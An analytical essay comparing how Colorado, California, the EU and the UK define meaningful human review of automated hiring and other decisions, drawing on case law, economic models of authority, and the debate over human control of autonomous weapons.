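*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. On Staney's account, the presumption now applies when the tool produces a score, ranking or similar output about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can use disagreement with the software as evidence to rebut the presumption. This change addresses the complaint about correlation, but the Chamber may not like it, because reviewing the output is now enough to trigger the presumption.

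In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Another factor under the rules is whether the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary, and the recruiters' two minutes on a low-scoring application might not be enough.

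### Four tools in one hiring process

Suppose the employer adds three more tools to its ranking system, so that software also summarises CVs, routes applications and checks identities.

The ranking is easy to classify because the definition of material influence explicitly includes ranking, and the presumption applies as soon as a recruiter looks at the list. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's guide to the August draft, advises employers to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered.

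A tool that condenses each CV into a paragraph, without a score, is probably outside the act. One of the nine exclusions covers summaries for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The August draft defined "other inference" to include any opinion or characterisation, so a summary containing "worked in sales from 2019 to 2024" would still qualify, while one containing "limited leadership experience" might not. A purely factual summary could still ruin someone's chances by leaving out their best job, and the act would not protect that applicant.

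The act also excludes some summarising tools from its definition of automated decision-making technology. The signed text exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". That phrase is unclear, and it doesn't obviously cover a recruiter reading CVs. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes it as "human review or administrative processing", which makes more sense and would exempt far more tools. The March draft and the attorney general's notice both have "of", like the signed text.

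The act does not cover routing as long as it stays administrative. Software that sends lorry-driving applications to one recruiter and office applications to another falls within the exclusion for routine decisions, which mentions "administrative routing". If the software sends some applications to a queue that nobody opens, it has affected who gets selected, and the exclusion no longer applies. The employer might then claim the exemption for tools that solely route information, which has no condition about influence. But that exemption requires human review, which the applications in that queue do not get.

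Applicants have the least protection from the identity check, which affects them most. Suppose it flags an application as fraudulent and the system closes the file before any human sees it. The act's exclusions by subject cover fraud prevention, including identity verification, however much influence the tool had. An applicant mistaken for an impostor after a surname change on marriage would have no right under the act to learn what happened, correct the record or ask for a human.

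A lawyer for that applicant could argue that the exclusion covers checking identities but not the rejection that follows. That argument is reasonable, but it would leave the exclusion covering very little. Legislators had a reason to protect fraud controls, since telling a fraudster why a check failed helps with the next attempt. That reason supports limiting what the employer must disclose, but it doesn't obviously support denying an honest applicant human review.

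### The act that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, which the new act replaced, treated the last case differently. It also exempted a list of technologies, and its definitions appear in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024). The list included anti-fraud software that did not use facial recognition, but no listed technology was exempt if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. An identity check that ended an application would therefore have counted as high-risk.

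The 2024 list had eight domains. The new one drops legal services and narrows "housing" to buying and leasing. Under the 2024 text, a decision counted only if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone got a service or on what terms. The new text replaces those words with "relates to", which Goodwin thinks will probably bring in more decisions.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new act's trigger is harder to meet than the 2024 one. Goodwin thinks "substantial factor" probably set a higher bar than "non-de minimis factor", which would mean the new act covers more. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, written about the draft that became the act, concludes that "materially influence" is the higher bar. Goodwin's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but the 2024 text defined "substantial factor" to require only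 that the software's output assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". The new act requires the output to actually affect the outcome.

Mondaq's reading therefore seems the better one. The change from capability to actual effect also matters in practice, because a firm could judge capability once, by examining the software, while actual effect depends on what each recruiter did with each file. Nobody disputes that hiring is covered, but two specialist readings of the same phrase reach opposite conclusions about which hiring software is covered. That disagreement counts against the claim that lists give notice.

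Businesses had opposed the 2024 law from the start. According to Woodruff, Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations about innovation and competition when he signed it, and in 2025 he and other leading Democrats pressed the legislature to delay it from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended, and the group's March proposal closely resembles the new act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice sued over the 2024 law, and in April 2026 the attorney general agreed to suspend its enforcement. The legislature repealed the law a month later.

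The new act dropped the duties to assess risks and to take reasonable care against discrimination, and Woodruff describes the overall change as a dramatic narrowing. A coalition of progressive and labour groups was still "cautiously optimistic" about the compromise. The episode suggests that lists have a political weakness, because each entry and exclusion can be bargained over separately, and an industry can seek an exemption for its own tools without arguing against the principle that humans should decide.

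Even the new act has not yet been shown to work. Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not final, and that a court order in xAI's case bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge decides.

### Europe's test without a list

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead identifies the decisions that matter by their effect, without naming domains. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The word "solely" sets a very strict test for what counts as a machine decision.

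The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruitment without human intervention. Firms must judge for themselves what else is "similarly significant". A list would give them clearer notice, but Article 22 can cover decisions that no list-maker thought of. It covers the identity check that closes a file, because no human is involved and the applicant loses the chance of a job. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by national or EU law. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law might authorise. A firm that relies on consent or a contract must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

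The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an employer can have recruiters click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had rejected an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

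The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

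Under the ruling, an outside vendor that scores job applicants may itself be making automated decisions whenever the employer relies heavily on its scores, even if recruiters sign off on each decision. If the employer runs the software in-house, the ruling helps the applicant less directly, and the question is again whether the recruiters took a real part in the decision.

"Draws strongly" is a matter of degree, like "materially influence", and the Court set no threshold. Colorado's trigger is still broader, because a score can have more than a trivial influence on a decision without dominating it. California's trigger is closer to Article 22's and covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

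Two later changes to Article 22, one enacted in Britain and one proposed in the EU, make automation easier to justify, but the rules still apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Britain inherited the article when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most such decisions, with safeguards, and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's version, which would let a firm rely on the exception for contracts even when a human could have made the same decision.

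### Annex III and the way out of it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a list. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists eight areas in which systems can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area includes particular uses, which for employment include systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. Colorado excludes advertising, so its list doesn't cover software that decides who sees a vacancy, although the EU's does.

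The annex classifies a system by its intended purpose, before the system is used in any decision. This gives firms more notice than a test applied to each decision afterwards. On its own, the list would also cover a lot of harmless software, so legislators added an exemption in Article 6(3). A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

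The EU version also uses Colorado's phrase, but it avoids a circular definition by stating what satisfies it. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system on the list that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

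The employer's ranking therefore stays high-risk, because it evaluates applicants from their personal data. Routing applications by type of job looks like a narrow procedural task, and the act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. A plain CV summary could count as preparation, but the tool would lose the exemption if it began to assess the candidate. The identity check probably counts as filtering applications, and the employment entry has no exception for fraud detection.

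The firm that supplies a system decides for itself whether the system is high-risk and must document that decision, although it has an obvious interest in the answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines under which a firm could not take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

Firms may struggle to classify their systems even in good faith. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not, and could not classify the remaining 40 percent. Unclear cases were common in employment, among other areas. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the study predates the final wording of Article 6(3) and an organisation that works with companies may be inclined to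 find a law unclear. Still, if close to two in five systems are uncertain, firms get much less notice from the list than its advocates promise.

The guidelines were supposed to help with this. The AI Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish them, but according to Bauer a draft was still open for consultation until June 23. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Bauer reports that an amending regulation, in force from July 27, moved them to December 2, 2027. Goodwin reports a political agreement in May to delay the act.

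The EU postponed its list six days before it was due to apply, and Colorado repealed its first one before it applied. Lists may well deliver the notice, equal treatment and cheap enforcement that legislators expect of them, but neither of these has been tested in practice. Article 22 is the only definition here that regulators and courts have enforced for years, and it contains no list.

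## The case for defining what the human must do

Article 22 doesn't specify what a human must do to keep a decision from being "solely" automated, so judges have had to decide this from the facts of each case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in April 2023 for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that humans had made the decisions, because specialists investigated each case and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court had accepted this defence in 2021.

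The appeal judges rejected Uber's argument. Uber had not shown what qualifications its specialists had or how much they knew, and there was no sign that anyone had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The judges held that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the reasoning behind them.

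A process standard puts questions like these into the rule, so a company knows them before it deactivates anyone. They would work equally well for a bank that closes accounts or a hospital that ranks patients. A list, by contrast, has to name the fields it covers, and Colorado's may miss Uber drivers and other freelancers. The drafter of a process standard also doesn't have to predict which uses of software will matter in ten years, because whatever the software does, it makes sense to ask whether the reviewer knew the case and could change the outcome.

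Process standards also come closest to what people say they want. The Rutgers respondents who accepted AI as an assistant in hiring care about who decides, so putting "hiring" on a list doesn't satisfy them. Only a definition of what the human must do can distinguish a recruiter who uses a score from one who merely passes it on.

A process standard alone doesn't establish which decisions it covers, though. The drafter still needs a list of decisions or a test of their effects, because nobody wants a trained reviewer to study the evidence behind every email that a spam filter deletes. The laws of Colorado, California, the EU and the UK all include one or the other.

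### Tracking and tracing

Judging whether a human "really" decided requires an account of what real control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that policy-makers and engineers were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it, and set out to supply one. The phrase came from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which armies commonly required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this requirement too loose because the operator may know only what the system provides, may have very little time, and may be swayed by how the system presents that information.

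Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an idea in the philosophy of free will called guidance control. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions, and if that way of making decisions would have led them to act differently given a good enough reason. The philosophers adapt this idea to machines by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour changes with the human reasons that matter. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the original definition, which requires that people be able to show and check that the system responds to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in their CV because they were caring for a dying parent, and the employer believes that such a gap should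 not count against anyone. If the system lowers the applicant's score because of the gap, it fails to track the employer's reasons. If the gap doesn't affect the score, the system tracks those reasons on this point, even if nobody at the company has opened the file.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals than on a causal connection, such as a hand on a lever. Engineers usually think of control as the causal connection. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on every rejection has that connection to each one but may add nothing to tracking.

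*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the hiring example, the recruiter knows that a low score usually ends an application but doesn't know how the software calculates it. An engineer at the vendor knows how the software calculates the score but doesn't know that this employer uses it to dispose of 8,500 applications a month with almost no review. Each has only half of the understanding required, so tracing may fail even though many people were involved.

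The account is most open to dispute over whose reasons the system should track. *Many roads lead to Rome* notes that anyone applying the condition must first establish whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones. If the employer's reasons are the relevant ones, a system that carries out a prejudiced employer's wishes is under meaningful human control. Defenders can reply that the condition refers to *moral* reasons, which excludes prejudice. But a regulator would then have to settle what makes a hiring decision fair before it could tell whether the decision was under human control, and people who agree that humans should decide disagree a great deal about what is fair.

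The theory also departs from the human-authority norm as most people understand it. A well-designed system backed by a knowledgeable person could satisfy both conditions without any human looking at a particular application. Many of the people who told Rutgers that they wanted a human to make the final decision would presumably be unhappy with that. Tracking and tracing are therefore a good argument for rules about what reviewers and designers must understand, but a weaker one for a rule that a human must handle every case.

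### A gate and a switch

Lawyers and engineers often describe the human's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these spatial metaphors hide a difference in the human's causal role. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without them. A human on the loop is outside a process that runs by default, and can step in to prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch.

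They find the dividing line between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves it. At level 6, the computer carries out its suggestion unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. This is one more step towards automation on the scale, but it means that the process goes ahead, rather than stops, when the human does nothing.

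The recruiters are gates, because no rejection goes out until one of them clicks "confirm". But if the employer replaced them with people who clicked "confirm" every time, the 8,500 applicants with low scores would get almost exactly the same letters. Requiring the click guarantees that a human takes part in the decision, but not that the human could recognise a bad score or would do anything about it.

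Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously, is able to do so, and can intervene when necessary to reduce the risks substantially. They define oversight as always corrective. A recruiter who approves every decision without judgement is not an overseer, despite being in the loop. A manager who doesn't approve any decisions may be one if they watch the pattern of rejections closely and can halt them.

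This leads Baum and Laux to compare two European laws. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require only that a human be present in the chain, so a perfunctory gate could satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that humans can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, which calls for a switch that somebody is ready to use. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the human link that Article 22 seems to require. They may be right about the wording, but courts have read more into Article 22. Uber had two gates, because two specialists had to agree, and the Amsterdam judges still asked what those specialists knew.

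Whether someone is in the loop or on it also depends on where the process begins and ends. The recruiter is needed to send a rejection but not to produce the ranking, which the software does alone. An employer could therefore accurately describe the same recruiter either way.

Timing matters too. Baum and Laux distinguish corrections made before a decision takes effect, corrections made in a later audit, and limits that people set in advance and can revise. Only the first kind can change the decision about a particular applicant. This fits the ICO's view that the people who chose the scoring weights do not count as involved in a candidate's rejection. Baum and Laux would count those people as having control if they watch the results and can revise the weights, but only over the process, not over any one decision.

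Employers will often be tempted to give one person both jobs, so that the recruiter who must click is also responsible for noticing when the software goes wrong. Baum and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and encourages people to defer to the machine. They recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern and that the system reveal disagreements, for instance by comparing the recruiter's judgement with a separate benchmark. These are design principles, which they did not test experimentally. Other researchers' experiments on how often human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes give little reason to rely on the gate alone.

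### Four legal tests

Colorado, California, the EU and the UK have each tried to legally define the human's role. Their tests share some vocabulary but serve different purposes.

| | Colorado | California | EU AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test is for | Defines the review that a rejected person can request | Decides whether the rules on automated decisions apply | Sets duties for those who design and use high-risk systems | Decides whether a decision is "solely" automated |
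| Power | Approve, modify or override the decision | Make or change the decision | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Not specified in the statute |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and any other relevant information | Not specified | Not specified |
| Skill | Training in how to conduct the review | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training | Not specified |
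| Deference to the machine | Must not default to the output | Must review and analyse the output | Must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The extent of profiling must be considered |
| Knowledge of the system | Its intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Enough to interpret the output | Its capacities and limitations | Not specified |

Colorado's definition is the most demanding as written. The reviewer has to consider primary evidence, such as the CV itself, not just a summary. They also need enough information to understand the main factors behind the score, although the vendor can keep its source code and model weights secret. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, suggested that vendors include instructions for working out those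 factors. It would also have required employers to tell rejected applicants what part any human reviewer had played. In one example, the employer discloses that the software's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the August draft also called for an independent reviewer who, where feasible, was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the reviewer could not rely on automated tools. The version adopted in November kept that ban. According to Staney, AI "may not assist", and the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

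But the Colorado review happens only after a rejection, and only if the applicant asks for it. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded scores and predictions from the right to correct wrong data, so an applicant who thinks the score is absurd has to persuade the reviewer to override it.

The EU's Article 14 is addressed mainly to the firms that build high-risk systems. They must design each system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions give people the means to intervene but don't require an overseer to examine any particular application. The EU is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits.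 As a rule, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The UK has the shortest test: whether there was "no meaningful human involvement". Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament did not list what a reviewer has to know or do, but it let ministers specify in regulations which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. For now, a British employer has to look to the ICO's guidance for nearly everything in the other three columns.

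None of the four tests sets a minimum time for a decision, although Colorado's rules treat adequate time as evidence of independent judgement. A recruiter can have authority, training and access to the CV but only two minutes to make the decision.

### How California narrowed its test

California's test has the same three main elements as Colorado's (knowledge, analysis and authority), but almost the opposite effect. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for a review that meets the standard. In California, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules apply only if the business makes a significant decision without human involvement that meets the standard, so they don't cover a decision in which a recruiter's involvement meets it.

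The California Privacy Protection Agency's formal proposal of November 2024 also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision, for example by producing a score that the human used as a key factor. That would probably have covered all 10,000 applications. After businesses objected, the agency removed that part in May 2025 and kept only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The employer can now argue that the rules don't cover the 1,500 applications its recruiters read carefully, and it will be tempted to argue the same for the rest.

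Official estimates suggest the change had a large effect. CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in 2025 that agency staff put the first-year cost to businesses at about $143 million, down from $834 million for the earlier version. Staff also expected about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered to avoid the requirements. The definition of human involvement was only part of the reason, because the agency also dropped other provisions, including those on behavioural advertising.

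The ICO's evidence from Britain suggests that many employers overestimate their recruiters' role in decisions. If Californian employers are similar, some that consider themselves exempt will have recruiters who would fail the three-part test. Businesses have a reason to overstate what their staff do when the definition of the human's role works as an exemption.

Businesses that remain covered must either let people opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Those that offer an opt-out must provide at least two ways to request it, according to the National Law Review. But a business need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that meets these conditions may therefore be able to reject applicants using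 software alone, without offering human review.

### What a right to overrule is worth

Three of the four tests give the human an explicit power to overrule the machine. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why that power does little on its own. The principal can always overrule the agent, but the formula for the agent's share of real authority, (1 − *E*)*e*, has no term for that right, because it changes nothing unless she knows enough to use it.

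In the hiring example, the software's share was 85 percent. Suppose the recruiters had needed a manager's permission to reject the software's advice, and a new law removed that requirement. Unless they also got more time or better information, the software's share would still be 85 percent.

Reducing it to 50 percent would mean reading 5,000 applications properly. At 20 minutes for each of those and two minutes for each of the others, the work would take about 1,830 hours a month and require twelve recruiters instead of five. Reading all 10,000 properly would require 21 recruiters.

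The employer has little reason to hire the seven extra recruiters. If the scores serve its interests fairly well, with α at 0.8, the extra recruiters raise the value of its decisions from 83 to 90 percent of what perfect judgement would achieve. With α at 0.95, the improvement is less than two percentage points. Under a process standard, the employer pays for something that mostly benefits other people, such as applicants the software misjudged, so few employers are likely to adopt one voluntarily.

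Software that sometimes declines to give a score would reduce *e*, the chance that the agent is informed. If it scored only 60 percent of applications, and the recruiters' careful reading was spread evenly across scored and unscored ones, the software's real authority would fall to 0.85 × 0.6, or 51 percent. In another 34 percent of cases, the software would give no score and no recruiter would have read the file carefully enough to judge it. Humans would gain real authority over those cases only if somebody read the files.

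The model also gives reason to doubt Colorado's requirement that a reviewer "does not default to the system output", if employers treat it as a matter of attitude. An uninformed principal follows the agent's advice because the alternatives are worse. If the recruiters left the 8,500 applications they had barely read undecided instead of following the scores, the employer would get 15 percent of the value of perfect judgement instead of 83 percent. The requirement makes sense only together with the one about primary evidence, because a reviewer who has studied the CV can rely on something other than the score.

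Even a careful reading can be less independent than it looks. A recruiter who sees a red score before opening a CV may look for reasons to reject it, a possibility that Aghion and Tirole leave out when they assume that an informed principal knows her own interests. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on how the machine represents the case. Reviewers in the second group can be well informed and still be a poor check on the machine. Colorado's ban on AI assistance during the review makes sense when the evidence is a CV, which a person can read unaided.

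The same ban would be hard to apply in an operating theatre. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. A reviewer forbidden to use the display would know less about the operation than the surgeon did. General process standards work well across domains, but the more precisely drafters specify the human's part, the more they must assume about the kind of decision the human is making.

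Training has similar limits. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that regulators assume people are capable of oversight but provide no way to develop that ability, which they want schools and professional courses to teach. Their argument is theoretical, and better education would not help a recruiter who has two minutes per file. But the argument helps explain why a training certificate is weak evidence that someone can recognise a bad score.

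Cost is the most serious objection to process standards, and legislators can reduce it by requiring review only on request. If one in twenty of the 8,500 applicants whose files got two minutes asked for a human review, the employer would have to conduct 425 reviews. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 142 hours, or less than a month of one recruiter's time. The software's real authority would fall only from 85 to 81 percent, and the benefit would go to people who knew their rights and had the energy to use them. But those 425 people would get a decision from someone who had looked at their case, which the Uber drivers did not get.

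Colorado's legislature defined in some detail what a reviewer must do but left open when an employer has to provide a review. How many people get one depends on what is "commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law promises factors for deciding this in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). Crenshaw complains that the state published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, so there is no official figure for that cost.

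## The case for leaving the terms open

Colorado's legislators had reason to use the open term "commercially reasonable", since they could not know what a human review would cost every employer in the state. Some lawyers and diplomats defend open terms even for the central question of what counts as human control. They think drafters should sometimes leave a term open when they could define it more exactly.

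### Signing first and defining later

Diplomats call wording *constructive ambiguity* when parties choose it because each can read it in its own way. A standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which in 1967 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text doesn't specify whether that means all of them. All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since.

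The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes how states could interpret "meaningful human control" of weapons differently. State X might think that a human must approve each action a weapon takes, State Y might be satisfied if a human can watch and veto, and State Z might count the original programming as control enough. All three can sign a text that requires "meaningful human control", but no exact text would suit them all. Crootof suggests that this may be the phrase's strength, because states often find it easier to agree on a principle and work out its content afterwards. For example, they declared that everyone has a right to life despite their different positions on abortion and capital punishment.

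In *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, a study of how the United Nations promoted gender equality, the political scientists Krook and True (2012) argue that norms that spread between countries tend to be vague, because governments can fill in the content to suit their own purposes. There is also some evidence that dispute over a norm's meaning can strengthen it. But a norm that spreads because every government can adapt it may change little in any country.

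### A definition that would outlaw the catapult

Leaving terms open also keeps drafters from locking in the wrong definition. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour restrictions, proposed minimum conditions for meaningful control. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that soldiers have attacked without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

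Crootof thinks such a definition could do harm. Some defensive systems shoot down incoming missiles, possibly before any human knows about them, so a rule requiring deliberation would endanger the people these systems protect. A guided missile may also kill fewer bystanders than a piloted bomber, even though the pilot is closer to the target.

The think tank's own definition requires informed decisions, sufficient information and properly trained operators. Crootof expects that states would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "properly" instead. If she is right, some of the precision that critics demand cannot be achieved, because each added detail introduces another word whose meaning is a matter of degree.

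The laws of war already rely on open terms. They forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause "unnecessary suffering". These terms settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. Governments are supposed to review each new weapon they develop against these tests. Crootof expects that adding "meaningful human control" to those reviews would gradually make the phrase more concrete.

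A vague term can also be harder to evade than a precise one. If a treaty gave officers at least ten seconds to review each target, an army could display every target for exactly ten seconds and have its officers approve them all. If the treaty instead required "meaningful human control", the army couldn't be sure that ten seconds was enough, just as two specialists turned out not to be enough for Uber. Uber had to convince a court, though, and uncertainty about a term deters a government much less if it expects to judge its own compliance.

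### Kaplow's arithmetic

Kaplow, who distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided, also compared the effort they require. Most of the effort for a rule comes at the start, when lawmakers study the problem and settle the details. A standard takes less effort to write, but everyone who applies it has to work out what it requires, including people planning what to do and officials who judge them later.

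In a simplified version of the model, a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall once the number of decisions exceeds

(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on how often a decision is made. The hiring columns cover one year at the employer with 10,000 applications a month. The military columns cover ten decisions over a decade about whether to use an autonomous weapon in an unfamiliar kind of operation.

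| | Hiring: rule | Hiring: standard | Military: rule | Military: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $2 million | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cost of each application | $5 | $25 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Number of decisions | 120,000 | 120,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost | $2.6 million | $3.1 million | $10.5 million | $3.5 million |

For hiring, the rule becomes cheaper after 95,000 decisions. This employer would reach that number in its tenth month, and a hundred employers of the same size would together reach it in about three days. For the military decisions, the threshold is 45, which would take 45 years at one decision a year.

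The variety of decisions matters as well as their frequency. The military rule is expensive because its drafters have to provide for, say, twenty different situations at $500,000 each. Ten decisions can use at most ten of those provisions, so at least half the drafting is wasted, and a real case may fit none of the provisions. Job applications are similar enough that one provision can cover thousands.

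Kaplow adds that a standard can turn into a rule over time. Once a court has decided a case and other courts follow it, people can look up the answer instead of working it out. Regulators can begin with an open term and define it more exactly for the kinds of cases that keep coming up, much as the ICO did when it published examples of what meaningful involvement requires.

The military example depends on the decisions being rare. An army whose drones decided on a thousand similar targets a day would pass the threshold of 45 in little more than an hour. Kaplow's argument therefore supports an open term for sending a new kind of weapon into a new kind of battle, but an exact rule for the weapon's repeated strikes.

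### From "appropriate" to "context-appropriate"

The main difficulty in writing an exact rule for autonomous weapons is getting governments to agree on it. They have discussed these weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so an exact rule has to satisfy even the most reluctant government, which could otherwise block it.

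The United States had already adopted an open term. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued on November 21, 2012, requires weapons to leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" to commanders and operators. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and between functions of a single weapon. It preferred "judgment" to "control" for the good reason that an officer who approves every strike by reflex may control the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so the Pentagon decides what is appropriate through a procedure it runs itself.

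The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* traces it to a 2013 policy paper on Britain's approach to unmanned systems, while Crootof dates its first influential use to a briefing for a 2014 meeting of experts. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, note that a number of states took an immediate interest in the phrase, though they had not done so with calls for a ban. Defenders of open terms would predict this. But by 2015 several states had complained that the phrase was "too vague, subjective and unclear".

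Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" was general and did not tie the standard to context. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts who conducted the talks, eventually called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "appropriate" and "judgement", which echo the Pentagon's directive, with the campaigners' word "control".

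The draft did give the phrase some content. It said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. They should also ensure that it could not significantly change its mission without a human, and that someone could deactivate it in time or it could disable itself. The draft set no numerical limits for these measures. Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) that delegations were still debating the meaning of the central phrase in September 2025.

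### What the consensus kept

On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a final report that included a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The elements left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards treaty talks, with nearly 130 countries in agreement.

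Governments reached consensus on the definition without settling what it covers. Earlier versions covered "functionally integrated" combinations of weapons and other technology, and the final one covers combinations "operating together". The chair said that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" but avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A military weather station, for example, may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording excluded the station because the battery did not need it, but the new wording may make the station part of an autonomous weapon.

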